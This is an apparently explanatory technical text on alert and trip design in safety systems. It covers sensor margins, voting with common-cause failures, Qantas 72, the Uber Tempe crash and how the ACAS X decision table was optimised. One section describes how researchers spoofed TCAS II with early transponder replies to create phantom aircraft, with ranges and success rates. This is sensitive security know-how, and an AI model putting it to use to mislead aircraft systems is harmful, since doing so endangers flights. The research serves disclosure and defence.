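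TCAS II withholds a resolution advisory (RA) when a track is very uncertain, while ACAS X weighs several possible states. Both approaches depend on a realistic description of the sensor errors. Asmar and Kochenderfer, for example, evaluated several versions of their logic with a standard model of TCAS sensor noise, so their results apply to real aircraft only to the extent that the model matches the noise in real sensors.

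A tracker can look excellent in a simulation that adds fresh random noise to every reading, because averaging removes that kind of noise. A more demanding test uses errors recorded in flight. Engineers fly two aircraft with accurate satellite positioning, compare the true positions with the tracker's inputs, and replay the measured errors in other encounters. Slow overtakes and the first few seconds of a climb should get the most runs, because the tracker's estimate is weakest there.

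### Margins below the limit

A margin covers the error that remains after filtering. In a plant, engineers start from the *analytical limit*, the pressure by which the safety analysis assumes the trip has acted. They then place the setpoint far enough below that limit to allow for instrument error.

Suppose the analytical limit is 100 bar and three random errors affect the measurement: 1.0 bar from the transmitter's calibration, 0.8 bar from changes in temperature and 0.5 bar from drift in the unit that compares the reading with the setpoint. Each error stays within its figure 95% of the time. There is also a bias of 0.5 bar, perhaps because the transmitter sits five metres above the vessel on a water-filled pipe and the weight of the water makes it read low.

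Adding all four figures would put the setpoint at 97.2 bar. But independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once, so engineers combine the random ones as the square root of the sum of their squares:

setpoint = 100 − 0.5 − √(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = 100 − 0.5 − 1.37 ≈ 98.1 bar

The bias stays outside the square root because it always acts in the same direction. The extra 0.9 bar of operating room is useful because, if the pressure normally peaks at 97.5 bar, a setpoint of 97.2 bar would shut the plant down in ordinary use. Even with a setpoint of 98.1 bar, a reading 0.6 bar too high at that peak will cause a spurious trip.

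The saving disappears if the errors share a cause. Suppose the calibration error also turns out to depend on temperature, so that on a hot day it and the temperature error both push the reading down. Those two errors should then be added before squaring:

√(1.8² + 0.5²) = 1.87 bar

The setpoint should have been 97.6, so the installed one is half a bar too high. Bench-testing each component would not reveal this, since every part could stay within its own tolerance. Engineers would need to put the whole measuring chain in a temperature chamber and see whether the components' errors move together. Drift is harder to test in advance because it takes months to develop. The best evidence is the reading that technicians record at each calibration before they adjust anything. For a new plant, those readings have to come from similar instruments elsewhere.

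A margin for measurement error also doesn't account for delay. If the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar per second and the shutdown valve takes four seconds to close, the pressure rises another 2 bar after the trip, which is more than the margin. The analysts have to allow for this rise separately when they set the analytical limit.

Robot designers combine error and delay in one formula. Some industrial robots work without a fence and stop when a person comes too close. The international specification for such robots, ISO/TS 15066, calculates the minimum distance as a sum of six terms:

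*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂

The specification uses slightly different symbols for the last two. The figures below are for an invented robot that moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | How far the person walks before the robot stops, at 1.6 metres per second | 0.64 |
| *S*ᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 |
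| *S*ₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 |
| *C* | How far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before detection | 0.20 |
| *Z*₁ | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 |
| *Z*₂ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.02 |
| *S* | Minimum distance | 1.21 |

Here the two position uncertainties are simply added. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead would reduce the total by less than two centimetres, so assuming that they are independent gains little. The uncertainty in the person's position is the harder one to estimate, particularly where a neural network locates people in camera images, because the network's errors may have no obvious upper bound.

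The formula is more sensitive to stale data than to poor accuracy. If a busy processor delivers each position half a second late, the person can walk a further 0.8 metres and the robot can move another 0.5. That total of 1.3 metres exceeds the separation distance, even though every position was accurate when measured. Testers can find this fault before deployment by moving a dummy across the boundary at a known instant while the processor runs at full load, then measuring the time until the robot stops. A stationary dummy would not reveal the delay, because its old positions would still be accurate.

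### Voting between sensors

No reasonable margin covers a frozen transmitter, so engineers install several channels, each with its own sensor, and combine their outputs by voting. The Boeing 737 MAX function that acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor had no other reading to check it against.

Let *p* be the probability that a channel fails to respond to a real hazard, and *q* the probability that it sends a spurious shutdown signal during some fixed period. A system with one channel has these same probabilities. If either of two channels can trip the plant, the system misses a hazard only when both fail, which has probability *p*². But a spurious signal from either one stops the plant, so the probability of a spurious trip almost doubles, to 2*q* − *q*².

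With three channels and a rule that two must agree, the system misses a hazard when at least two channels fail. There are three possible pairs. Each pair fails while the remaining channel works with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³, so

missed trip = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

The same reasoning gives 3*q*² − 2*q*³ for a spurious trip. With *p* and *q* both at 1%, the results are:

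| Arrangement | Missed trip | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it improves both figures at once, by a factor of more than 30 in this example.

These results depend on the channels failing independently. A technician may miscalibrate all three transmitters on the same afternoon, or their sensing lines may freeze on the same night. Reliability engineers represent this with a *common-cause share*, usually written β, which is the fraction of channel failures that affect every channel at once. If β is 5%, then 5% of the 1% failure probability, or 0.05%, bypasses the voting altogether:

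missed trip ≈ β*p* + 3[(1 − β)*p*]² = 0.05% + 0.03% = 0.08%

The shared failures now contribute more than the independent ones. If engineers make each channel ten times as reliable, the independent part falls by a factor of 100 but the common-cause part falls only by a factor of ten, and it then accounts for about 95% of the total. Adding a fourth identical channel does not reduce the common-cause part. Engineers can reduce it by using sensors from different makers or with different operating principles, connecting them at separate points and giving their maintenance to different people.

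β is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Shared failures are too rare to estimate it from one plant's records, so engineers generally choose a value using a checklist that scores features such as physical separation. Routine tests also reveal little about β. The usual test disables one channel and confirms that the other two still trip the plant, which they will unless they are wired wrongly. Testing for common causes requires disturbing all the channels together, for example by chilling every sensing line or interrupting a shared power supply, and it can cover only the causes that people have anticipated.

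In many modern aircraft, several systems depend on satellite navigation, so a false signal can cause errors in all of them at once. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, describes how false positioning signals near conflict zones reach the clocks, displays and ground proximity warning systems on the same aircraft. This can trigger a pull-up warning when the aircraft is at a safe height. One researcher who tracks the interference estimates that it affects about 900 flights a day, and an airline pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to silence the terrain warnings with an inhibit switch. Doing so stops the false alerts, but the crew could then miss a real threat.

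### The false alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, a month after the collision over the Potomac, airliners approaching Reagan National Airport received alerts about an aircraft that did not exist. Longo and colleagues reconstructed the events from radio recordings and from the data that aircraft broadcast automatically during a resolution advisory (RA). Over about three hours, eight aircraft reported RAs and two more received only traffic advisories (TAs). Three abandoned their approaches.

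In the broadcasts, the phantom appeared as an aircraft with an older Mode C transponder, and 106 of the 110 messages gave it the same altitude. Its median distance was 0.2 nautical miles. Pilots saw nothing there, although the weather was good enough for visual approaches, and the controllers' radar showed nothing either. Because the phantom appeared above the airliners, TCAS II issued instructions to descend. Crews reported their height as around 1,200 feet, close to the lowest height at which the system gives that instruction.

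Two manufacturers built the aircraft between 2004 and 2021, and each aircraft carried its own TCAS II. Independent faults are very unlikely to have produced the same phantom in all of them. A failure rate calculated for one unit does not cover an event like this, in which a single source misled every unit within range.

TCAS II conflicted with two independent sources, what the crew saw and what the controllers' radar showed, but neither can override it. Pilots have to follow a resolution advisory even when they see no other aircraft, so anything that feeds false data into the transponder channel determines the response.

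According to a letter from two senior House Democrats, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the FAA told congressional staff that it had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service system for detecting or disabling drones, activated at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range, with filtering to protect neighbouring bands, and concluded that the Secret Service had operated it outside those conditions and without the required notice. FlightGlobal reported that Senator Ted Cruz had blamed testing by the Secret Service and the Navy in the same band as TCAS at a Senate hearing in March, and that the FAA's acting head confirmed his account.

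The Secret Service said it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day, in a statement quoted in FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). The statement came before the letter and covers only testing. The letter includes a question about whether the "activation" was a test or a response to a suspected drone, so the statement could be true even if the agency's equipment caused the alerts. The FAA's spectrum measurements are the strongest public evidence on the cause, though outsiders know them only through the letter.

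Longo and colleagues go further and call the event consistent with a deliberate attack. If the phantom had been a stationary object, circles drawn around the airliners at the reported distances would have met at one point, and they did not. The phantom seemed to keep pace with each aircraft in turn. A real aircraft that close should have been visible, so the researchers favour the explanation that a transmitter on the ground imitated a transponder and made itself appear nearer than it was. They place it about 900 metres from the centre of a small area of restricted airspace near the approach path. That location fits the FAA's explanation quite well, but the researchers caution that finding a source does not establish who operated it or why. *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* (Funk, 2025) quotes Cruz as saying that the agencies had caused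 the alerts inadvertently.

### Deliberate deception

The deception is possible because TCAS II cannot check who sent a reply. A genuine transponder waits a fixed interval before answering an interrogation, and TCAS II subtracts that interval when it converts the reply time to a distance. A transmitter that answers early therefore appears 150 metres closer for every microsecond it is early. For years, researchers could not meet this timing requirement. One early attempt was so slow that the false aircraft would have appeared about 900 kilometres away.

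Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, were the first to succeed against certified equipment. In a laboratory, they placed false aircraft on the TCAS display and triggered RAs. Their timing was good enough for the attack to work from up to 4.2 kilometres away. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded in January 2025 with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, stating that no mitigation exists for false aircraft but that exploitation outside a laboratory is unlikely. The alerts at Washington began less than six weeks later. The advisory also covers a second weakness that could let an attacker posing as a ground station switch RAs off. A newer transponder standard or ACAS X fixes this one completely.

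After the Washington alerts, the same group built a version that imitates the older Mode C transponders, because the phantom had appeared to use one. In low-power bench tests inside a shielded enclosure, it reduced the apparent range by 1.9 kilometres, which shows their explanation is technically possible. The researchers did not test it on aircraft in flight.

Replacing TCAS II with ACAS X would not remove the problem. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues cite simulations of attacks on ACAS X that succeeded in 44% to 79% of cases and moved the aircraft 590 feet from its path on average. Rejecting any target that does not also broadcast its satellite position is an obvious defence, but it would also make the system ignore real light aircraft that have only a Mode C transponder.

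Tests like these laboratory experiments would have exposed the weakness before TCAS II entered service. A conventional test programme presents genuine, damaged and missing replies. Its designers have no reason to include correctly formed replies from a nonexistent aircraft unless they consider that someone might deliberately transmit false ones. To test for accidental interference, engineers could expose several installed units at once to nearby military and security transmitters, though this would cover only transmitters that exist at the time.

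No such test can cover every future transmitter, so detection in service also matters. Longo, Ratto and colleagues show that the data broadcast during RAs would have narrowed the source's location to about 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert, after two aircraft had encountered it. According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026), the FAA still lacks tools to detect interference as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it. The agency has begun looking for a system that can do this, according to Ryan's *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System* (2026).

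### Confirmation delays

A system can avoid responding to a brief disturbance by waiting to see whether it lasts. Suppose noise pushes a reading over its threshold in one sample out of 20. If the system acts only after three consecutive samples over the threshold, independent noise will trigger a response in one of every 8,000 sets of three samples (20 × 20 × 20), on average. Waiting also delays the response to a real threat by two samples. It gives much less protection if a disturbance lasts for several samples, or if disturbances recur in step with the delay.

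The accident on Qantas flight 72 happened because false sensor readings recurred at an interval that matched a delay in the flight control software. On 7 October 2008 the aircraft, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes the dive to the flight control computers, which commanded the nose down in response to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw unbelted passengers against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

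Only one of the aircraft's three air data units was faulty. It produced intermittent spikes, probably by attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another, and sent them out marked as valid. The flight control computers compared the angles from all three units and, when they agreed, used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and for 1.2 seconds used a remembered value, which FlightGlobal describes as the most recent valid one.

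This dealt with a single spike very well. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart defeated it.

| Time after the first spike | Faulty unit | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Spike | Remembered value |
| Up to 1.2 seconds | Normal again | Remembered value |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike | Average that included the spike |

When the holding period ended, the computers went back to using live data, which included the second spike. Suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike read 50. The average would be 26 degrees, an angle at which an airliner's wing would have stalled. Lowering the nose is the correct response to a stall, so the response rule acted correctly on the estimate it received.

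The redundancy was sufficient to prevent the accident. Two of the three sensors were correct throughout, so taking the middle value of 2, 2 and 50 would have given 2. But the designers had added a time rule to the comparison, which caused the system to accept the bad value.

Airbus had reviewed the design, assessed its safety, and run tests and simulations in the early 1990s, but none of this work revealed the fault. The ATSB concluded that the process had not fully considered the effect of frequent spikes. A fairly simple test could have exposed the fault. Engineers could feed pairs of false spikes into the computers, varying the gap between them from 0.1 to 3 seconds and the length of each spike from 0.1 to 1 second, both in steps of 0.1 seconds, for a total of 300 runs. They would not need to know what might cause such spikes. They would need small steps, though, because a coarser set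 of gaps, such as every half second, would have missed the dangerous one.

Reliability figures would not have prompted that test. The pitch-down was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The ATSB found this rate to be within the certification limit for a failure of that severity. The same unit on the same aircraft had produced similar spikes in 2006 without causing a pitch-down, so the accident depended on timing as well as the fault.

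Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, a notice on the corrective action, the new software checks the consistency of the three angles in other ways and monitors each one for oscillation. If it finds a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, so any later spikes from the unit are ignored.

### The one-second wait at Tempe

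Uber's test vehicle used the other kind of delay, which held back the response itself. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo controlled by Uber's automated driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 investigation report describes the sequence of events.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It could not classify her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her previous positions when predicting her path, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it never produced a steady estimate that she was walking into the car's lane, despite having several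 seconds of usable readings.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent, but it delayed its response for one second. Uber called this *action suppression*. The company was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software used the second to verify the hazard and look for another path, or to let the human operator take over. The operator had been looking at a phone. When the second ended, the system calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. It was designed in that case to sound a warning and slow the car only gradually, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

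With the one-second delay, the system had to recognise a hazard at least 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time from 44 miles per hour. At that speed, a car covers almost 20 metres every second. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops it in about 28 metres, a distance it would otherwise travel in 1.4 seconds, and the delay adds another second. The system recognised this hazard 1.2 seconds before impact. It was then too late to stop, but braking hard at once could have reduced the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour, if the brakes had taken effect immediately.

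The earlier confusion over classification caused a longer delay than the suppression did. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, made other changes and replayed the recorded sensor data through the updated software. This version identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The same method would have worked before the car went on public roads, given a suitable recording. Testers could have made one by pulling a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track, away from any crossing, and then measured the time from the first radar detection to the first braking.

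## Choosing thresholds when false alarms and missed threats both cost

Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because it expected the software to detect some false emergencies. When real threats are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 is a real threat, and a detector responds to 99% of real threats and 1% of harmless encounters. In a million encounters, it catches 99 of the 100 real threats but also responds to 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless encounters. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are correct, or about 1%.

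A second rung can sharply raise the share of alerts that are correct. If it checks each alert against equally good, fully independent evidence, it passes 98 of the 99 real threats and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless encounters, so about 49% of its alerts are correct. But the two rungs together miss 2% of real threats instead of 1%.

Shared errors remove most of this gain. Suppose 10% of the first rung's wrong alerts come from a fault that also affects the second, such as a transponder that reports the wrong height. All 1,000 of those alerts pass the second rung, along with about 90 of the other wrong alerts, so only 8% of the second rung's alerts are correct. If the rungs share 90% of their errors, only 1.1% are correct, hardly better than with one rung.

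The two alert levels of TCAS II fall between these cases. A resolution advisory uses later readings than a traffic advisory, which helps against random noise, but both rely on the same track. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts recorded around busy US airports came during normal operations. About half involved aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically while at least one crew kept clear by sight.

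### Correct alerts against unnecessary ones

Suppose a system calculates a threat score from noisy data. Harmless encounters score 0 on average and real threats score 3, and noise spreads both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a million encounters with 100 real threats, four possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Real threats caught | Real threats missed | Unnecessary alerts |
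|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 32 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 22,700 |
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 158,600 |

James Kuchar, a collision avoidance researcher, called the curve that plots the share of real threats caught against the share of harmless encounters that trigger an alert the *system operating characteristic*. The ideal system would be in the top left corner, with every threat caught and no unnecessary alerts. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, while better sensors or predictions shift the curve towards that corner.

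Each step down the table catches more threats but adds more unnecessary alerts for each extra threat caught. Going from 4 to 3 adds about 39 unnecessary alerts per extra threat caught, going from 3 to 2 adds about 630, and going from 2 to 1 adds about 10,000. If a missed threat is as bad as 100 unnecessary alerts, 3 is the best of these thresholds, and if it is as bad as 1,000, 2 is the best. The choice also depends on how common real threats are. If they were ten times as common, each extra detection would add only a tenth as many unnecessary alerts, and 2 would be the best threshold even if a missed threat were only as bad as 100 unnecessary alerts.

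Lincoln Laboratory researchers drew such curves in the work that led to ACAS X. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) simulated each encounter twice with the same random numbers, once with the system and once without. An alert was unnecessary if the aircraft missed each other without the system. The comparison also showed which alerts had caused a conflict. In their simplified head-on problem, about 80% of encounters ended safely when the system almost never alerted, and up to 99% did when it alerted often. Most alerts from a simplified version of TCAS II were successful, but most were also unnecessary.

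To find the best policy, engineers have to compare acting now with all the opportunities to act later. A simpler rule is to act whenever the probability of harm, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of acting. If a plant trip costs $100,000 and prevents an explosion that would cost $50 million, the plant should trip under this rule when the probability of an explosion exceeds 0.2%. The rule assumes that the decision is now or never. The 2010 report gives a counterexample in which a collision is certain if the system never alerts, an alert now might fail, and an alert at the next step is certain to work. A system following the simple rule would alert at once, although waiting is better.

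### How ACAS X gets its table

The designers of TCAS II wrote rules and then tested them. For ACAS X, engineers instead write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, assign a cost to each undesirable event, and have a computer find the best response to every situation. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version whose situations consist of five variables:

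| Variable | Values on the grid | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 | 21 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 | 21 |
| The other aircraft's vertical speed | The same | 21 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 | 41 |
| Current advisory, and time until the pilot responds | None, climb in 4 seconds, climb in 3 seconds, and so on | 23 |

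Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 8.7 million situations. In each one, the system can order a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or issue no advisory. Once an advisory is active, the system can continue it, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it or end it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes a later version with 16 advisories.

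The model also assumes that an aircraft not following an advisory changes its vertical speed at random each second, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. In the simplest version, the pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds. A more realistic version gives the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but some pilots respond immediately and others very late.

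The penalties are 1 for a near mid-air collision, 0.01 for an alert, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing it. The system receives a reward of 0.0001 for each second without an advisory, which favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed.

A method called *dynamic programming* then works backwards from closest approach, one second at a time:

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ]

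*J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from situation *s* with *k* steps left. *C* is the immediate cost of action *a*, and *T* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′ one second later. The sum covers every situation that might follow. Because the computer has already found the costs for *k* − 1, it does not have to list whole flight paths. It filled the 2011 table in less than a minute.

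### A small example by hand

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the system makes decisions only at 20, 12 and 4 seconds before their closest approach. This example uses the costs above and invented probabilities.

With 4 seconds left, aircraft at the same height have a 50% chance of colliding, and aircraft at least 200 feet apart have none. The pilot needs 5 seconds to respond, so an advisory cannot change either probability.

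With 12 seconds left, two aircraft at the same height have a 60% chance of still being at the same height at the next decision if the system does nothing, and a 4% chance if it orders a climb. Aircraft already at different heights have a 1% chance of drifting back to the same height, which an advisory would prevent. If both aircraft are climbing at the same height, reversing to a descent leaves a 10% chance that they stay at the same height.

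At 20 seconds, the other aircraft has a 40% chance of starting to climb before the next decision, a 40% chance of starting to descend, and a 20% chance of staying level. An early climb avoids the collision unless the other aircraft climbs too.

| Seconds left | Situation | Cost of no new advisory | Cost of the best new advisory | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Same height | 0.50 | 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51 | Do nothing |
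| 12 | Same height, no advisory yet | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.03 | Climb or descend |
| 12 | Apart, no advisory yet | 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 | 0.01 | Do nothing |
| 12 | Same height, both climbing | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.06 | Reverse |
| 20 | Same height, no advisory yet | 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.010 | 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.034 | Wait |

At 20 seconds the best choice is to wait, even though the aircraft are at the same height. An immediate climb has a 40% chance of matching the other aircraft's climb, and the system would then have to reverse course vertically. By 12 seconds the other aircraft has usually moved away, and if it has not, the system still has time to act.

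The result depends heavily on how the other pilot is likely to behave. If the chance of that pilot staying level were above about 64%, with the rest split evenly between climbing and descending, an immediate climb would have the lower expected penalty, even with the penalties for each outcome unchanged.

The full table delays advisories when the aircraft are at nearly the same height, and it starts none just before a collision. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The lack of advisories just before a collision is partly due to the pilot model. If the model assumes a fixed five-second response, the table starts no advisory in the last five seconds. If it allows for faster responses, advisories become worthwhile closer to the collision. A tester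 who sees no advisory four seconds before a collision therefore needs to know which pilot model the engineers used.

Satellite operators face a similar choice between manoeuvring early and waiting for better tracking data. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) lets the satellite either manoeuvre or delay the decision at each step. An adjustable weight balances fuel use against the penalty for manoeuvring unnecessarily.

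### Acting on an uncertain estimate

The table gives a cost for each action in a known situation, but the sensors leave the situation uncertain. ACAS X therefore works from its weighted set of possible situations, called a *belief state*. Every second, it looks up the cost of each action in each possible situation, interpolating between grid points, and takes the average weighted by probability:

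expected cost of *a* = Σ *b*(*s*) × *J*(*s*, *a*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*. The system selects the action with the lowest average, a method engineers call QMDP. Q is a common symbol for the value of an action, and MDP stands for *Markov decision process*, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken.

In the example, suppose that with 12 seconds left there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft is safely above and a 40% chance that it is at the same height. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.123. Descending has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.018, so the system orders a descent. A system that acted on only the most likely situation would do nothing. With these costs, descending is better whenever the chance that the other aircraft is at the same height exceeds about 2%.

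Weighing several possibilities can also prevent unnecessary alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared two ways of estimating the time until two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, which is uncertain because either aircraft may turn. In a million simulated encounters, using a range of times with probabilities instead of a single estimate reduced alerts from 939,745 to 540,113, while near mid-air collisions rose from one to two. The range allowed for the chance that the aircraft would pass safely to one side.

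The belief state can also include the probability that the pilot is not following the advisory. The system raises this probability if the aircraft continues to descend after an order to climb.

Engineers cannot put everything into the table in advance. As Katz and colleagues describe, ACAS X adds further costs during flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground. When another aircraft's system sends a message not to climb, ACAS X adds a large cost to every upward advisory. These rules for inhibiting advisories and coordinating between aircraft are outside the optimised table, so engineers have to verify them too.

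QMDP can make waiting look better than it is because it values each action as if all uncertainty about the situation would vanish after the next step. In the example, waiting at 20 seconds has an expected cost of 0.010 because the altitude reports will show by 12 seconds whether the other aircraft has moved. If the reports were too coarse to show this and the system did nothing, the expected cost would be 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.064.

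The method also gives actions no credit for improving the sensor information. The 2010 report argues that this hardly matters for airliners, because climbing or descending has little effect on how well their sensors measure. It could matter for a drone with a narrow camera view, which might need to turn to keep the other aircraft in sight. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues use a model for such sensors that includes the uncertainty in the planning, but finding the exact best policy for such a model is usually computationally infeasible.

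### Setting the costs

Nobody can measure how many unnecessary alerts are as bad as a collision. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose their first costs "somewhat arbitrarily". They suggest varying the cost of an alert, plotting the resulting safety and alert rates, and choosing the point that meets the required safety level with the fewest alerts.

The test used two alert costs on encounters generated from a model of US radar data. The policy was a cautious version, optimised for the worst of three levels of random motion.

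| System | Cost of an alert | Encounters with a near mid-air collision | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised table | 0.01 | 0.03% | 96% |
| Optimised table | 0.10 | 0.29% | 83% |
| TCAS II | – | 1.13% | 93% |

Raising the penalty for alerts tenfold removed about one alert in seven and made near mid-air collisions ten times as common. The system was safer than TCAS II with either penalty, so that comparison does not show which penalty is right.

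A single alert cost was not enough to produce a system pilots would accept. Holland and colleagues describe a 15-month effort that produced nine successive versions of the ACAS X table. The team ran each version on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 real ones, and examined hundreds individually. The first version was already much safer than TCAS II, but it reversed its advisories nearly five times as often. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict.

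The first version had correctly followed the penalties it was given. The penalty for a reversal was small compared with the penalty for a collision, and none represented the confusion of a crew that hears ten contradictory orders. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version issued reversals about two-thirds less often than TCAS II.

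The first three versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS II overall but more orders to climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Many climb and descend orders then became instructions to level off or to avoid climbing or descending. As a side effect, ACAS X had to strengthen its advisories 6% more often than TCAS II, because it now started with the mildest advisory that seemed safe.

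Engineers can also infer how bad experts consider an alert relative to a collision from their choices between systems. Suppose an expert prefers a system with 12 collisions and 40,000 alerts to one with 10 collisions and 50,000 alerts. The expert considers 10,000 alerts worse than two collisions, so one alert is worse than 0.0002 of a collision. If the expert also prefers the first system to one with 20 collisions and 30,000 alerts, then 10,000 alerts are not as bad as eight collisions, and one alert is not as bad as 0.0008 of a collision. Engineers can narrow this range by asking the expert to compare more systems.

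The ACAS X developers used this approach, called *preference-based learning*, according to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019). Experts do not have to state weights or demonstrate the ideal manoeuvre. However, their answers reflect only the measures they see. For example, an expert who compared only collisions and total alerts could not have objected to the ten reversals.

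### Does optimisation make the trade-off explicit?

Supporters of optimisation argue that it makes the trade-off explicit. In TCAS II, the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts is spread across many thresholds and special cases, and the 2010 report says that the justification for some of its rules has been lost. In ACAS X, anyone can see that the system weights an alert at a hundredth of a collision, and can question that weight. The 2010 report also proves that, if the model is correct and the grid is fine enough, no other policy with the same alert rate has fewer conflicts. Optimised policies are also quicker to change, whereas the last revision of TCAS II took nearly six years even though it changed only a few things.

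The team adjusted the costs until the system behaved acceptably, which weakens the first part of this argument because the final figures do not reflect a prior judgement about how bad a collision is. The infinite cost for a second reversal is in effect a rule, and closely resembles the TCAS II limit of one reversal when the geometry changes. Reviewers can easily inspect the costs, but to understand them they also need to see the behaviour that led the team to choose them.

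A more serious objection is that the policy depends on the accuracy of its model. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can fall when pilots don't respond as the model assumes. The 2011 tests give some reassurance. A table optimised for one level of random motion outperformed TCAS II at every level tested, from none to almost twice that for which it was optimised. It also did better on encounters from the radar-based model, which has a very different structure.

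Those tests did not cover behaviour that was missing from the model. On approaches to parallel runways, aircraft fly close together on purpose and rarely collide. The model did not include this, and in 2012 Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that ACAS X issued 38% more advisories there than TCAS II. The developers responded with a separate table for such approaches. The optimised policy therefore seems fairly robust to wrong numbers in its model, but much less so to missing kinds of behaviour. Engineers can look for these gaps by comparing alerts for each type of operation, because the total can improve while one category gets worse.

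The table is also hard to read because it has millions of entries, too many for anyone to review one by one. Engineers plot slices of it, with height on one axis and time on the other, but covering the whole 2011 version would take 10,143 plots. By contrast, *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) describes geometric rules for choosing a manoeuvre that use only five fixed thresholds. One of them treats any aircraft slower than 3 metres per second as stationary, and an engineer can question that figure directly.

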